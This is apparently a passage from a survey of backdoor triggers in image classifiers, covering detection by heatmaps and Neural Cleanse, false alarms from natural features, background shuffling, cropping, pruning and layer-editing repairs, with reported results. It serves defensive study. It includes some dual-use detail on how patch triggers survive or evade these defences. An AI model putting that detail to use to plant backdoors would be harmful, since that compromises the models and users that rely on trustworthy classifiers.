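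In the same examples, the backdoored networks' heatmaps looked much like the clean networks' on pictures without the square. An owner could therefore inspect heatmaps for thousands of ordinary photographs without the trigger and find nothing wrong. Heatmaps are more useful for locating a trigger in a suspicious image than for discovering an unknown one.

An attacker may also try to make the heatmap highlight the wrong place. Chou et al. and Doan et al. both considered this in their tests.

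### Natural features that look like triggers

Some ordinary objects behave like triggers in these tests. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors recognise stop signs with steady confidence on almost any background, presumably because all stop signs have the same shape and colour. TRACE would flag them, so the researchers added a step that compares each suspicious object with reference pictures of its class and ignores close matches. Because stop signs are detected so consistently, they also used one as the object that TRACE moves around the picture.

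Neural Cleanse has a similar problem. *Pick your Poison* describes a reconstructed "trigger" for the aeroplane class in CIFAR-10 that looks like an actual aeroplane, and reports that a reconstructed pattern can succeed almost every time for an unpoisoned class. In the face-recognition model with 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 labels besides the real target. Wang and colleagues consider such labels unusually vulnerable and so worth a warning.

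Pal and colleagues show how reliance on a misleading feature can itself cause a false alarm. They started from an earlier method that multiplies all of an image's pixel values by 2, 3 and so on up to 12, capping them at white. An ordinary picture washes out and its prediction tends to change, while a strong trigger patch can keep its effect. The method counts how many of the multiples leave the prediction unchanged and, at the setting Pal and colleagues used, flags an image if more than half do.

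One of the false alarms was a picture of a cat. When the researchers multiplied its pixels by 9, the cat vanished and only a yellow patch remained, but the model still output "cat". It also output "cat" when they pasted the patch onto a black image and a slightly noisy one. On a picture of another object, the patch did not change the prediction. So the model used the patch as a clue when nothing better was available, but the patch was much too weak to be a useful trigger.

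This is a single example, and Pal and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms had the same cause. A more common cause was a dark object, which kept its shape when the picture became brighter.

They reduced the false alarms by searching for a mask that keeps only the pixels where a trigger has its effect. The search alternates between using the current mask to decide which training images are suspicious and adjusting the mask so that the predictions on those images stay the same when the images are multiplied by it. If the mask keeps little except the corner with the patch, a clean image loses both its object and any misleading background. The table gives the results for the patch in the bottom right corner, with 10% of the training images poisoned.

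| Training images | Patched images flagged, original method | Patched images flagged, with mask | Clean images flagged, original method | Clean images flagged, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.9% | 100% | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.5% | 100% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 99.3% | 100% | 15.7% | 0.6% |

Deleting every flagged image also removes clean images flagged by mistake, which can lower the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues retrained a model without the flagged images and cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 81.4%. At the same false-alarm rate, the owner of the dog dataset would delete about 7,700 clean images to remove 500 patched ones. On the ImageNet subset, where there were few false alarms, the attack's success rate fell to 0.1% and accuracy did not change.

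Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a planted feature cannot be distinguished from a natural one from the data alone, and these errors are examples of this problem in practice.

### Shuffling the backgrounds

A developer who controls training can try to neutralise background triggers without finding them. One way is to cut every object out of its image and paste it onto the background of a random image from any class.

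In the running example, 500 of the 50,000 images have the patch in the background, and all 500 are labelled "dog". The shuffle puts each of these backgrounds behind a random object. Since 5,500 of the 50,000 images are labelled "dog", about 11% of the patched images now have that label. The share is about the same among images without the patch, so the patch no longer predicts the label.

Real segmentation software makes mistakes. Suppose that in a fifth of the 500 patched images, it keeps some background along with the object, including the patch. The classifier still labels those 100 images "dog". About 11% of the other 400, or 44 images, get the label by chance, which brings the total to 144 of 500, or 29%.

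Whether the backdoor survives depends mainly on the patched images that do not show dogs. Of about 460 such images, 104 would be labelled "dog". A model that learned these proportions would give a patched cat a 23% probability of being a dog, so it would still output "cat". The patch would have to stay attached in about 47% of cases before "dog" became the more likely answer. These estimates assume that the segmentation makes mistakes equally often for every class, and that the model learns the proportions rather than memorising individual images.

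Shuffling does not correct the labels, so the training set still contains 500 horses, trucks and other objects labelled "dog", now in new surroundings. They should do little damage to clean accuracy because they make up only about 1.1% of each class.

Shuffling should work even better against a clean-label attack, which has no false labels. If the attacker had patched 500 real dogs, patches attached to a dog would stay on it, while about 360 of the 400 patches that moved would land behind other objects with correct labels. Training on a patched cat labelled "cat" lowers the weight the classifier gives the patch.

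Shuffling can lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, as experiments by Xiao and colleagues showed. It also can't remove a sticker on a stop sign, and it doesn't help someone who receives a model after training.

### Masking and cropping

The owner of a finished model can black out the background of each image before classifying it. This removes any patch that lies wholly in the background, whatever it looks like, but leaves a patch on the object untouched.

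Masking the background fails if the segmentation model, which processes the same image as the classifier, mistakes the trigger patch for part of the object and leaves it in the image. The segmentation model might also have a backdoor of its own, since *Poisoning the Pixels* describes attacks that make such models report objects on empty background. It would be safer to get the segmentation model and the classifier from different sources.

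The mask also has to be applied to the input rather than to the network's final features, because Aniraj and colleagues found that those features already contain background information. A classifier trained on whole photographs may do poorly on masked ones, as Xiao and colleagues' network did on objects against a black background.

Cropping takes less computation because it doesn't require finding the object. Suppose a three-by-three patch sits in the bottom right corner of a 32-by-32 image, and the software keeps a random window of 28 by 28 pixels. Of the 25 possible windows, 16 contain none of the patch, eight contain part of it and one contains all of it. Even a patch that survives may fail to trigger the backdoor because its position in the picture has changed, unless that position varied during training. However, a patch nearer the middle would be inside every window.

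Random crops and flips are routine in training image classifiers, so many developers already have some of this protection without intending it. Pal and colleagues left them out because cropping and flipping can weaken attacks. Attack success rates in such experiments may therefore be higher than an attacker would achieve against normal training.

### Repairing a backdoored model

Wang and colleagues found that the simplest repair, training the model a little longer on clean images, hardly affects a patch backdoor. They gave each of four models one more pass through clean training images, using a tenth of the original data for three and all of it for the fourth, which had a small training set. The attack still succeeded more than 93% of the time.

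As in the two-input model, training on clean images doesn't change the patch's weight. Lowering it requires training on images that contain the patch and have correct labels. Wang and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the patch, then added it to a fifth of the training images without changing their labels.

| Model | Attack success before repair | After training on clean images | After training with the reconstructed patch | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy with the reconstructed patch |
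|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% | 96.5% | 92.9% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 95.7% | 97.4% |

Another option is to switch off the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed patch. In the second-to-last layer, the most responsive 1% of neurons were enough to make the backdoor work. But in the traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues had to switch off nearly 30% of the layer's neurons before the attack failed, because other neurons could take over, and clean accuracy fell by 5 points. Switching off neurons in the last convolutional layer worked better. With at most 8% of the neurons switched off, the attack's success rate fell below 1% on all four models, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points. This is consistent with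 Gu and colleagues' finding that the trigger neurons in their sign detectors were in the same layer.

Abad and colleagues removed patch backdoors without a noticeable loss of accuracy by combining further training with switching off neurons. Whole-image triggers were more fragile, and further training alone greatly weakened them.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, treat planted triggers and natural misleading features as the same fault and repair both by editing a single layer. The method needs at least one pair of images, one with the feature and one without it. Let W be the layer's weights, k its input for the image with the patch, and v its output for the image without the patch. The edit changes the weights so that the layer's output for k moves towards v, by adding the matrix

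u(C⁻¹k)'

to W. The matrix C records which inputs the layer receives across many images and how strongly they vary together. If the edited layer is to output exactly v, then

u = (v - Wk) / (k'C⁻¹k)

For any other input j, the output changes by a fraction of this correction, equal to j'C⁻¹k divided by k'C⁻¹k. The inverse of C gives the most weight to directions that are rare in the layer's inputs. If the patch activates features that little else activates, the fraction is close to zero for clean images, so the edit hardly affects them. Low variation along a direction, which makes a trigger easy to plant in the theory of Seddik and Seddik, here makes the trigger easier to remove without side effects.

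The best layer to edit varies. Yang and colleagues found that the same kind of edit to a ResNet-18 had very different effects depending on the layer, so always editing the last one, as earlier methods did, is unreliable. They instead gradually turn the patched image into the clean one, measure how much each layer's features contribute to the change in the model's output, and use these measurements to estimate which layer's edit would correct the output most.

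They report that a single pair of images can be enough, and they applied the method to both planted triggers and skin-lesion pictures from the ISIC archive. But to make the pair, somebody first has to find the patch and remove it from at least one image. The edit would work the same way on useful evidence, such as a deer's antlers, so the owner also has to judge whether the classifier should be using the feature.
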